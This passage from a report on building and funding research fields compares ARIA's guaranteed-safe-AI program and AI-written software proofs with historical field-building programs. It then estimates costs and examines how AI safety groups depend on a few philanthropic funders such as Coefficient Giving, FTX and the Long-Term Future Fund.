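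Google DeepMind chose a more complicated target, the code that protects messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proof covers the machine instructions a phone's processor runs, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

The method is very close to ARIA's original workflow. A person guides an AI agent that writes the specification, other agents search for proofs, and a small checker accepts only proofs of the specification that people approved. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower figure of more than three million. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and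 describe the processor, which is a lot to read carefully but amounts to about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

These companies have shown that somebody other than ARIA will pay for AI-written proofs about software, but not yet that guaranteed safe AI can sustain itself. The agenda's goal is to limit what an AI system may do in the world, while most of this work involves proving that ordinary programs do what their programmers intended. A processor is also much easier to model than a power grid, because its designers wrote down how it should behave.

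There are smaller signs that ARIA's own researchers are forming a community. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead separate theory projects, published a joint paper in April 2026 on proving that a whole system is stable by combining proofs about its parts. This matters for large physical systems, where nobody could verify everything at once. Capucci and Myers share a funder and may have worked together before, so their collaboration would be stronger evidence of a community if it continued after the grants ended.

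Ammann has also looked for people outside ARIA's grants. MATS's *Nora Ammann* page lists her as a mentor for people who want to start organisations or build a field. Martínez Suñé still helps run the fellowship in Argentina that he began setting up after PIBBSS. If either of them attracts people whom ARIA doesn't pay, that will be better evidence that the agenda will last than another funded project would be.

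### Did the program lose its safety aim?

ARIA says it stopped paying for work that others would soon do anyway. If that is right, general AI models should now be able to do most of what the £18 million team would have trained them to do, and other organisations are likely to use ARIA's tools, because nobody else was building similar ones.

The autumn results support the first prediction for proofs about software. By waiting a year, ARIA got access to far better provers at no cost to the program. However, the cancelled organisation that ARIA had wanted to create would also have had to meet high standards of governance and security, and the companies that now supply the AI don't have to meet them.

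A less favourable interpretation is that a program for an unpopular safety agenda has become a program for better cybersecurity. If so, we would expect its theorists to return to ordinary mathematics as their grants end, and its new recruits to leave for security companies. The tools might become popular while very few people use them to limit the behaviour of AI systems. ARIA's reorganisation in August 2026 fits this interpretation, since it moved the program from a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". But the heading matters much less than the research, and at least one cybersecurity project is about containing AI agents, which is clearly a safety problem.

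The two interpretations fit different decisions. ARIA had good reason to cancel the machine-learning award, because AI companies were already producing the skills it would have paid for. The same reasoning doesn't justify dropping the second phase of physical applications, because companies have not rushed in the same way to prove that AI can safely run a power grid. Such a demonstration would also have addressed the critics' doubts about modelling physical systems.

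ARIA's reasoning also raises doubts about its new priority. If ARIA shouldn't pay for work that AI companies will do anyway, it now has to explain what its eight teams will verify that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their partners won't. Plausible answers include neglected software that no large company owns, or tools that anyone can inspect and reuse. The red team may also judge the work more strictly than a company would judge its own.

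ARIA could still return to the original question. It is considering extensions for the strongest physical application teams and has left open the possibility of another applications call in 2027. A future funder would learn more about guaranteed safe AI from one serious test on a supply chain or an energy network than from several more verified programs. The program is due to end in December 2027, so such a test would have to start very soon.

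## How much money and how many years: evidence from older fields

ARIA's Safeguarded AI will have lasted less than four years when it ends in December 2027. No AI safety program is old enough to show whether that is enough time to establish a field. But American foundations and government agencies have deliberately built up research fields since at least 1960, and fairly good records exist for four of their programs, which covered biomedical engineering, behavioural economics, materials science and the microbes that live inside buildings.

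A funder would like to know how many researchers each field had at the start, what the money bought, and what was left ten years after the funding stopped. The last is the hardest to find out, because three of the four fields have not yet gone ten years without funding. One funder still supports its field, another handed its program to a second government agency, and a third left only about seven years ago.

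### Biomedical engineering

Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who built a large electrical connector company, died in 1975. His will created the Whitaker Foundation, which chose to fund biomedical engineering at a time when government agencies were turning down proposals that combined engineering and medicine. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006), the foundation started with a bequest of $131 million and had awarded $825 million by the time it closed in 2006. More than $710 million of that went to biomedical engineering.

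The field was already fairly large. The Biomedical Engineering Society's *Celebrating 35 years of Biomedical Engineering* counts about 40 American degree programs in 1975, about 50 in 1990 and more than 100 in 2003. The number of programs grew by only about a quarter in Whitaker's first 15 years, then doubled in the next 13.

Around 1990, the foundation's governing committee decided to spend everything by 2006. Before that decision, the foundation gave away about 5% of its assets a year. *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005) reports that its spending then rose to as much as $70 million a year. A booming stock market paid for much of this spending.

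The foundation's money went to two main things. One was helping young researchers start their careers, and they received $275 million over the last 15 years. Anderson's *Whitaker F'dn awards to end* describes the final round of 44 grants, worth just over $10 million in total. Peter Ma, who worked on materials for regrowing cartilage, told Bloom that he hadn't been ready to compete for money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and the Whitaker grant supported him until he was.

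The other was permanent posts and the buildings to house them. Boston University (2001) received $14 million over five years and added $18 million of its own to pay for a dozen new professors, graduate fellowships, and teaching and research space. Johns Hopkins used $17 million for a new building and ten professors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*. The University of Pennsylvania matched a $14 million grant with $42.8 million, according to Penn Today's *Whitaker Foundation Announces $14 Million Grants To Support Research, Education In Penn*. A university that has put in three times as much as the foundation has a strong reason to keep the department open after the grant ends.

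By 2006 other funders had arrived. NIH had opened an institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering in 2000, and the Chronicle expected it to award $270 million in 2006, about a third of what Whitaker gave in 30 years. These figures stop at the year Whitaker closed, so they show how well prepared the field was for the closure but not how it fared afterward. The field did survive, and biomedical engineering departments are now common at universities.

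Whitaker's spending coincided with rapid advances in biology, so nobody can say with much confidence how much of this the foundation caused. Peter Katona, its last president, thought the advances in biology were the main reason for the growth, followed by students' interest in the subject. He credited the foundation with speeding things up, which is a modest claim for a funder to make in a book that his foundation paid to publish. Shu Chien, a professor of bioengineering in San Diego, guessed that without Whitaker the field would have needed another 20 years.

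### Behavioural economics

In the early 1980s, a few psychologists and economists were studying how people's decisions differ from the rational ones that economic models assume. Eric Wanner of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation wanted to help them work together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told him that nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on such a project. Kahneman said that economists willing to be influenced by psychology needed support, and he thought it futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics.

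Wanner took the advice. Sloan's first grant in the area let the economist Richard Thaler spend the 1983–84 academic year with Kahneman, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's history of the program. Wanner then became president of Russell Sage, which put $8.3 million into the field between 1986 and about 2011. From 1994, some of this money paid for a two-week summer school every other year for about 30 advanced doctoral students and junior professors. Several participants later became leading figures in the field.

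Wanner hoped to persuade economists, but he recalled that at a 1986 conference in Chicago, finance economists presented papers that mostly tried to ridicule the new work. The summer school began eight years later, and the field took even longer to become respectable.

Kahneman's advice makes sense as a way to recruit. Economics departments hire economists, who train more economists, so a converted economist could bring in successors at a university's expense, which a psychologist with the same ideas usually couldn't do. Kahneman would presumably have told PIBBSS to spend some of its money on AI researchers willing to learn from biologists.

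The Russell Sage Foundation still runs the summer school and gives small grants to doctoral students, so its funding has never ended. But it spent an average of about $330,000 a year, far too little to employ a whole field, so universities pay the researchers' salaries. The NOMIS Foundation's *Attentional and Perceptual Foundations of Economic Behavior* calls behavioural economics one of the leading branches of economics, but says many departments still give it less room in their core courses than its influence would justify.

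### Materials science

ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, had a much larger budget. In 1960 it offered Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania four-year renewable contracts for laboratories in which physicists, chemists, metallurgists and others would study materials together. DARPA's *Materials Science* records nine more contracts over the following years.

The only detailed figures are for 1969, when, according to DARPA, the laboratories had $18.7 million, 600 professors and 2,400 graduate students, and 360 people completed doctorates. Most of the professors presumably already had university posts when the laboratories opened, so the 600 can't all count as new recruits. There is no comparable figure for 1960.

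Universities had run interdisciplinary projects before. *From materials science to nanotechnology*, a history of Cornell's centre, argues that the new part was a group of similar laboratories funded long enough to become stable institutions. A professor could take on a doctoral student in such a laboratory without worrying that it would close before the student finished.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science, took over the laboratories in 1972. They were still federally funded ten years later, and some of their successors still are. Lab Manager's *Center for Materials Research's NSF Funding Extended, Increased* describes a renewal for Cornell's centre more than 50 years after it began. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *UW will launch materials engineering research initiative with major NSF sponsorship* reports $18 million over six years for one of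 the 21 current centres. That centre involves more than 30 professors, so the grant comes to at most about $100,000 a year per professor.

Materials science is therefore good evidence that a government can build a field by funding it for many years, but weak evidence that the field could have survived without that funding. It may still count as self-sustaining by the definition in "When a research community can sustain itself", because a different agency chose to fund it after the founding agency stopped.

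### Microbes in buildings

Of the four, the Sloan Foundation's effort to study the microbes in homes, offices and water systems is the closest, at least in scale, to a program for a small AI safety agenda. Microbiologists knew little about ventilation, and the engineers who understood it had rarely considered microbes. According to the foundation's *Microbiology of the Built Environment*, Sloan wanted federal funding to replace its own and a community that would outlast its program.

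*Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community* (Hicks, Coil and colleagues, 2019) examines the results of Sloan's funding. Starting in 2004, Sloan spent $51 million over 15 years on research, meetings, software and data. The average grant was $335,000, but half were for $125,000 or less. The first papers appeared in 2008, four years after the first awards, and the number of papers peaked in 2016.

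To see whether a community had formed, Hicks and colleagues compared 393 researchers who had written Sloan-funded papers with 698 others who published often in the same journals. By 2012, about 10% of all possible pairs in the Sloan group had written a paper together, and the share stayed near that level afterward. In the comparison group, it never rose above about 2.5%. The difference remained when they excluded people with fewer than 50 papers, mostly early-career researchers.

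This probably overstates the effect of the money. Most people entered the Sloan group by co-writing at least two funded papers, which almost guarantees that they had co-authors in the group. The comparison researchers qualified through high individual publication counts. Smaller networks also tend to be denser, though that would explain less than half of a fourfold gap. Hicks and colleagues also date the community's formation to about 2008–2010, before Sloan's research awards began to grow quickly in 2011. Either the small early grants produced most of the effect, or many of these people would have found each other anyway.

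Hicks and colleagues also couldn't test whether the program achieved its main aim of getting microbiologists and building scientists to work together. Only 30 of the 80 researchers they asked gave their field, and publications didn't show which fields the rest belonged to.

In 2017 Sloan gave a last grant of $1 million to the University of Oregon research centre it had helped start, partly to help the centre find a lasting source of income, according to the Sloan Foundation. In 2022 NSF gave a group of universities $26 million over five years to study and improve the microbes in buildings, according to Work in Mind's *US researchers to investigate built environment microbial communities to support healthier buildings* (2022). That is $5.2 million a year, more than Sloan's average of $3.4 million even after adjusting for inflation, and NSF can renew the grant for five more years.

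Sloan got the federal money it wanted, but a pandemic had by then made people care about what was in indoor air. A single large grant could also end in 2027, leaving the field in much the same position as before.

### A field that stalled, and two that grew

One of the failures in Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report for Open Philanthropy, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, is molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Small numbers of people have promoted it since the mid-1980s, and philanthropists kept it going, but it never attracted much scientific interest. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, the field's founder. Most of what scientists now call nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science.

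The machines may be infeasible, which would be enough to explain the outcome. Muehlhauser suggests that the field's advocates may also have made things worse. They wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of chemists, who might otherwise have joined them or helped them get grants. Chemists then kept them out. Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. By one cryonicist's account, researchers who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists from joining.

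He is very uncertain that any of this mattered. Still, researchers working on a small agenda need jobs, and those jobs are usually in the neighbouring field. A founder who tells machine-learning researchers that their work is worthless insults the people on hiring committees.

Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, had a better start. Henry Manne ran economics courses for law professors and judges, and a fellowship for economists who wanted law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts. Between 1985 and 1989, the John M. Olin Foundation and other conservative donors gave at least $4.45 million to build the field. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programs, other leading law schools wanted their own, and at least eight got one with Olin's help between 1986 and 1989.

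Early work in this field was also easy. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. This ease may be the largest difference from the theoretical safety agendas. A program can pay people while they wait for results, but it will probably have to do so for longer than Olin did.

Some of the same donors had also spent millions on conservative law firms that achieved little. Those firms were organised by region and close to local businesses, which tended to drop their principles when the government favoured them. A critical report in 1980 persuaded several foundations to move their money to other organisations, which did much better. How the donors used their money evidently mattered more in this case than how much they spent.

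The other main success Muehlhauser describes is bioethics. He estimates that foundations and other early funders spent $10–20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did the obvious things and were lucky, because doctors had neglected the subject just when courts and government commissions needed experts on it.

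### What a field and a researcher cost

Old sums look misleadingly small, so the table below adjusts them for inflation using rounded multipliers based on US consumer prices. Academic salaries have generally risen faster than prices, so the same work would probably cost more today than the adjusted figures.

| Program | Spending at the time | Multiplier | In 2026 dollars | Yearly average in 2026 dollars |
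|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science, 1969 only | $18.7m | 9 | $168m | $168m |
| Biomedical engineering, 1976–2006 | $825m | 2 | $1.65bn | $55m |
| Bioethics, about 12 years | $10–20m | 7 | $70–140m | $6–12m |
| Microbes in buildings, 15 years | $51m | 1.4 | $71m | $4.8m |
| Law and economics, 1985–89 | $4.45m | 3 | $13m | $2.7m |
| Behavioural economics, 1986–2011 (Russell Sage only) | $8.3m | 2 | $17m | $0.7m |

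The most expensive program cost more than 200 times as much per year as the cheapest, and both fields succeeded, so there is no standard price for a field. ARPA had to equip laboratories and support thousands of people, while Russell Sage could rely on existing economics departments. Russell Sage also had help from Sloan, whose spending on behavioural economics is missing from the table.

The cost per person varies less, although the units are not the same:

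| What the money bought | Sum divided by number | Cost at the time | Multiplier | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place at Russell Sage's summer school, if the school had used its whole budget | $8.3m ÷ 270 | $31,000 | 2 | $61,000 |
| One author in the Sloan group, over the whole program | $51m ÷ 393 | $130,000 | 1.4 | $180,000 |
| One professor in an ARPA laboratory for a year, with an average of four graduate students | $18.7m ÷ 600 | $31,000 | 9 | $280,000 |
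| One young researcher's grant from Whitaker | $10m ÷ 44 | $227,000 | 1.8 | $410,000 |
| One new professor at Johns Hopkins, with a building (Whitaker's share) | $17m ÷ 10 | $1.7m | 2 | $3.4m |
| One new professor at Boston University, with fellowships and space (both shares) | $32m ÷ 12 | $2.7m | 1.9 | $5.1m |

The figure of 270 assumes nine summer schools of 30 people each. The last two rows overstate the cost of a professor because they include buildings, which last for decades and serve many other people. But they show why permanent posts cost a funder around ten times as much as starter grants. A starter grant supports someone for a few years, whereas a permanent post can continue after its first holder has left and the program has ended.

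Most of these programs paid only part of the cost of a researcher, because a university usually covered the professor's salary in return for teaching. Timaeus, by contrast, planned to spend about $2.5 million on eight staff in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. For about that much per year in today's dollars, ARPA could support one professor's research and four graduate students.

### The price of changing a scientist's topic

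*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses NIH records to estimate what it costs to persuade an individual scientist to work on something else, which historical averages don't show. NIH sometimes sets aside a fixed amount of money for a topic it has chosen and invites applications, and scientists decide whether to apply.

The study measured how close each invitation was to a scientist's earlier work by comparing its wording with that of the scientist's published abstracts. It then estimated how the chance of applying depended on that similarity, the money available and the number of competitors the scientist could expect. If scientists will apply for a less familiar topic only when the award is larger, the extra money is roughly the cost of getting them to change topics.

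According to the 2018 working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to shift research topics by one standard deviation of similarity took four times as much money, an extra $1 million a year. These numbers imply an ordinary award of about $330,000 a year. One standard deviation is a small change. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) gives the example of a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animals and methods.

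The exact figure is uncertain. ACSH puts the premium at about 65%, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase, and the abstract of the published version gives no dollar amount, only the claim that a small change of topic requires substantial funding. The finding that similarity matters much more than money seems firmer. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

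According to ACSH, many scientists returned to their main interests when the award ended, and the working paper concluded that lasting change would probably need much larger and longer investments. But Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, a benefit that may outweigh the extra cost.

If the $1 million is in mid-2000s dollars, it is worth about $1.6 million today. With one year of that premium, Whitaker could have given nearly four young researchers their start. A program for an unpopular agenda should therefore look first for people whose work is already close to it, as ARIA did with its category theorists, and for students who haven't yet chosen a topic. It should be wary of trying to persuade eminent researchers in distant fields to switch.

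Myers studied established health researchers who were deciding whether to enter a competition that about one applicant in five won. A guaranteed three-year post might persuade people to change direction for less money, especially if they were already worried about AI. But an established biologist who moves into alignment is making a much bigger change than one who starts studying a different virus.

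### Why the comparison is weak

Most failed fields leave little record. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because good sources existed, and he found many of them through earlier collections of philanthropic history, which are likely to favour successes. His conclusion that the obvious methods often work is reasonable for the cases he read, but nobody knows how many other funders held workshops and endowed professorships in fields that failed and were forgotten. If only one program in four succeeds, establishing a new field costs, on average, four times as much as the successful programs suggest.

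Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in what it shows. Russell Sage wrote the account of its own work, and the University of California at Davis, where most of Hicks's team worked, had received seven of Sloan's grants.

Universities were also easier to work with. In the 1960s American universities were expanding quickly and needed professors in almost every field. In the 1990s they were willing to commit tens of millions of dollars to biomedical engineering because they expected it to attract excellent students and a growing industry to employ them. They can't count on either with agent foundations. Universities hiring in AI also have to compete with companies that pay far more.

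The greatest difference may be speed. None of the successful programs here did its work in three or four years. Sloan's first papers took that long to appear, and biomedical engineering hardly grew for 15 years. A program that began in 2027 and lasted as long as Sloan's would end in 2042. ARIA's original thesis lasted little more than two years. If AI systems soon do much of the research themselves, a funder may need fewer people than these fields did, or newcomers may finish their training after the important decisions have been made.

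### A range for an alignment subfield

With those reservations, the history suggests spending over ten to fifteen years. The total depends mostly on who pays the salaries.

| Circumstance | Basis for the estimate | Total in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Universities already employ people close to the agenda | Between Russell Sage's $0.7m a year for ten years and law and economics' $2.7m a year for fifteen | $7–40m |
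| Universities would have to create posts | Ten posts at $3.4–5.1m and thirty starter grants at $0.4m, or the whole of Sloan's program | $46–71m |
| The program has to pay everyone | Forty researchers at Timaeus's cost per person for ten years | $125m |

These totals could well be off by a factor of three in either direction. Each row depends on one or two cases, and the first two rows come almost entirely from fields that succeeded. The third covers only salaries, and the researchers would need another source of funding when it ended. None of the rows includes much computing, which could easily double the cost of an agenda that involves training large models.

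Even so, the comparison suggests that recent programs lack time more than money. ARIA's budget of £59 million, about $75 million, is slightly more than Sloan spent on research into microbes in buildings, adjusted for inflation, but ARIA planned to spend it in about a quarter of the time. Spread over twelve years, the same budget would provide nearly £5 million a year. That pace would have been too slow for ARIA's demonstrations, but it might have suited the theorists better, since few universities are advertising posts in the mathematics of safe AI.

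## What happens when the main funder leaves

A twelve-year budget helps only if the funder pays for all twelve years. Few funders promise that, and most small safety agendas would struggle to replace their largest funder.

This dependence can develop without anyone planning it. Most funders turn down an unpopular agenda, so the work starts with whichever one agrees to support it. That funder's staff learn enough about the work to judge it, and if they like the results, they renew and increase the grant. A second funder that looks at the agenda a few years later finds that the group already has a rich supporter. It may reasonably conclude that its money would only replace what the first funder would have given anyway, and spend it elsewhere.

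A group can also become more dependent on its main funder by succeeding. Suppose it has a budget of $400,000, half from one large funder and half from several small ones. If the large funder raises its grant to $1.5 million, the small funders' share falls to 12%, even though none of them has left. The group is now in single-funder dependence, meaning that no other funder could replace the largest one if it left. Timaeus and PIBBSS may both have been in this position in 2025, when Open Philanthropy supplied most of their known income.

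### Three ways to lose the money

A funding cliff is a sudden, large drop in a community's income. Three kinds of shock can cause one, and they differ in how much time researchers have to react.

| Shock | Warning | Money already promised | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder collapses | Almost none | May never arrive, and recipients may have to return earlier payments | Receive many requests at once |
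| The funder changes its priorities | Often several months | Usually arrives, sometimes with a final grant | Can step in if they like the agenda |
| The funder delays a renewal | Little, because each new date may also slip | Arrives late | May not know there is a gap |

A delay is the least dramatic of the three but can be the hardest to manage, because the director has to choose between laying people off, perhaps needlessly, and waiting, at the risk of running out of money before the funder decides. Delays are common. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Schmidt Sciences planned to decide on two AI safety calls by the end of the summer but had announced no winners by 1 November. The head of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds admitted that problems with its 2026 process had delayed decisions.

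### How concentrated the money is

Manifund lists 13 philanthropic funders of AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounted for 72% of their combined giving in 2025 and may account for 54% in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
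| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Seven others | $32m | 6% | $138m | 7% |
| Total | $566m | | $1,852m | |

These totals are rough. Coefficient's figure for 2025 combines its AI fund, which gave $324 million, with a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. Counting only the AI fund would lower Coefficient's share to 67%, but Coefficient's public records also omit some grants. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it includes. Without that money, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%.

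Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and those grants are counted again under BlueDot's name.

Different funders may also be spending the same person's money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's funds, and in 2026 Moskovitz funded $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round. A group with grants from both may appear to have two independent funders even though much of both grants comes from the same fortune.

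Even with these uncertainties, the other funders could not easily replace Coefficient. They expect to give about $850 million combined in 2026, and would have to more than double that to keep total funding the same.

A funding total for the whole field can still mislead about any one agenda. ARIA isn't on Manifund's list because it is a government agency, yet some theorists working on guaranteed safe AI may depend on it entirely. Manifund's totals also leave out the Astera Institute, which mainly backs Simplex, Adam Shai's research organisation. If Astera stopped funding Simplex, Simplex might be in serious trouble, but Coefficient's share of those totals would not change.

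### New donors who own the same shares

New donors could reduce this dependence, and many may arrive soon. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion, although only part of it would go to AI safety. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects a similar amount if both companies list their shares.

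These donors' finances would be linked because most of their wealth is in two companies in the same industry. If those shares lost half their value and the donors kept giving at the same rate, their donations would fall from $37 billion a year to about $18 billion. A safety group with five such donors could lose money from all of them at once.

TNW argues that the budget for checking AI would then shrink just as the case for checking it became stronger. Whether the case became stronger would depend on why the shares fell. After a serious accident, the need for safety research would probably grow. If investors had concluded that AI was less capable or less profitable than they hoped, some of the research might be less urgent. In either case, researchers would have to find new funders when many other groups were looking too.

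According to Manifund, the funder Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from the major AI companies or their employees.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was part of the philanthropy of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). In its first few months it made more than 250 grants and investments. Outside experts chose many of these, using budgets the fund had given them.

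The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that they did not expect the fund to be able to honour many of the grants it had promised.

According to a New York Times count cited in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic received $500 million of that as an investment. The rest averages a little over $400,000 per organisation, which could easily be most of a small research group's budget.

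FTX's grantees also couldn't rely on money they had already received, because the bankruptcy court might order them to return it. ABI, an association of insolvency professionals, summarised a Reuters report that some university researchers never received the funds FTX had promised, while others were trying to pay back their grants before anyone ordered them to.

Recipients with other income fared better. The news organisation ProPublica was still due payments in 2023 and 2024 from another Bankman-Fried foundation, which put them on hold. According to Fortune, ProPublica's leaders told employees that they would use other resources to continue the work and keep the team. An independent researcher living on a single grant would not have had other resources to use.

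Open Philanthropy filled part of the gap. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it invited people who had lost FTX money to apply, but said it would judge them by its usual standard. It reports recommending $753,162 to help individual recipients change careers or find new work, and it also made separate grants to organisations. There seems to be no public count of how many FTX recipients applied, how many succeeded and how many left the field.

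Grants from Open Philanthropy also became harder to get. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky (2022) explained that if FTX stopped giving, Open Philanthropy would have more applicants and have to reject a larger share of them. Shares in Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, had also fallen. Open Philanthropy therefore paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and related community-building until it had worked out a new standard.

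To set a new standard for longtermist funding, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, then considered how far down the list they could afford to go. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, reported that only about 40% of the money would clearly have met the new standard, and another 30% would have met it under some conditions. His best single estimate was that 55% of the money would have qualified.

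FTX's collapse therefore also hurt groups that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy might have backed an agenda with some hesitation in early 2022 but rejected an equally good proposal for it a year later. Karnofsky still expected total spending in these areas to stay level or rise, so the collapse mainly affected which projects got money.

### Good Ventures changes its priorities

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay for Coefficient's grants, announced it would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one program. Its leaders had taken on too many subjects and did not have the time and energy to engage with each. Good Ventures said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

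A cut of 5% is small for a foundation, but a group working only in one of the areas cut could lose its whole income. The foundation wasn't short of money, so cheaper research would not have solved the problem. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz said that attention, energy and political influence were scarcer for him than capital, and that defending unusual grants used up all three. An unpopular agenda is more likely to need that defense.

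Good Ventures also decided not to fund research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject. About a year later, *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* announced a consortium of Longview Philanthropy (which advises wealthy donors), Macroscopic Ventures (the donor behind the Cooperative AI Foundation) and The Navigation Fund. The consortium offered research fellowships and support for career changes, and sought applied work through Longview's *Request for Proposals*. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year, describes this as the first large funding call devoted to the subject.

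Good Ventures became willing to fund research on digital minds again in October 2025, and Longview Philanthropy ran another funding round that closed in July 2026. The field therefore recovered, and it may now have more independent funders than if Good Ventures had funded it from the start. It was lucky that AI companies had begun to take the question seriously by then. The new funders may not all be dependable. Manifund notes that The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, which seems never to have materialised.

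Lightcone Infrastructure had a harder time. It runs the Alignment Forum, the discussion site LessWrong and a campus in Berkeley where researchers meet. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records $2.96 million in funding over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for the parts of Lightcone's work that Open Philanthropy would no longer support. Good Ventures then stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone at all. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone as saying that two of its three biggest funders had disappeared, leaving the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the same account, most Open Philanthropy staff in this area still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

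In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (November 2024), Lightcone asked readers for about $3 million to cover its next 12 months. It survived, but a year later it again told donors that it would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million. In 2026 it started Lightcone Commons, which helps donors choose grants. One of the first donors to use it was Moskovitz, whose foundation had stopped funding Lightcone two years earlier.

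A funder can also withdraw support from one person. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth in October 2026, three days after announcing its awards, because he had made public statements that it considered contrary to its values. Wentworth had received an earlier, faster grant from the fund. Agent foundations has so few researchers and funders that such a decision could affect a noticeable share of the work.

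### The Long-Term Future Fund runs down

The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for the first PIBBSS fellowship, made small grants to individuals and new projects. It gave about $5–6 million a year until 2024, usually in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants worth $1.2 million. Total philanthropic spending on AI safety that year was hundreds of millions of dollars, but the fund most suitable for newcomers had almost stopped making grants.

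According to *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund had been the most obvious place to apply, and sometimes the only one, for much technical safety research outside universities. An unpopular agenda often starts with one person who has no employer, so it needs such a fund more than an established agenda does.

The fund closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, by one of its managers, gives several reasons. The managers worked part-time and had other projects they considered more valuable. Grants to individuals, companies and policy work also caused legal and reputational difficulties for the charity that hosted the fund. The author had begun to avoid grants that would be awkward for the charity, even though some of them were among the most promising.

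The fund had about $3.7 million left at the end, three times what it had given in 2025, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Funding can therefore stop suddenly when the people who choose and process grants run out of time. The managers put about $2.8 million towards existing applicants and projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head.

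The successor fund is supposed to serve many of the same people. Its staff acknowledge in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that applicants who can't get an answer in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead. But by 1 November, the fund had published no grants and was warning applicants on its application form to expect longer waits than usual.

Another public fund, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, was closing at about the same time. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the charity could not simply transfer its recommendation to the Transformative AI Fund, because its evaluation had covered a different team. Small donors who relied on such recommendations therefore lost two familiar choices.

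BlueDot filled some of the gap for individuals. By November it had awarded 1,276 grants, almost all in 2026, totaling $9.15 million, more than the old fund usually gave in a year. It answered requests for up to $20,000 in five days on average. But most of its grants came after the worst of the shortage. The people who didn't recover are probably those who needed a first grant in 2025, and no funder's records would show what they did instead.

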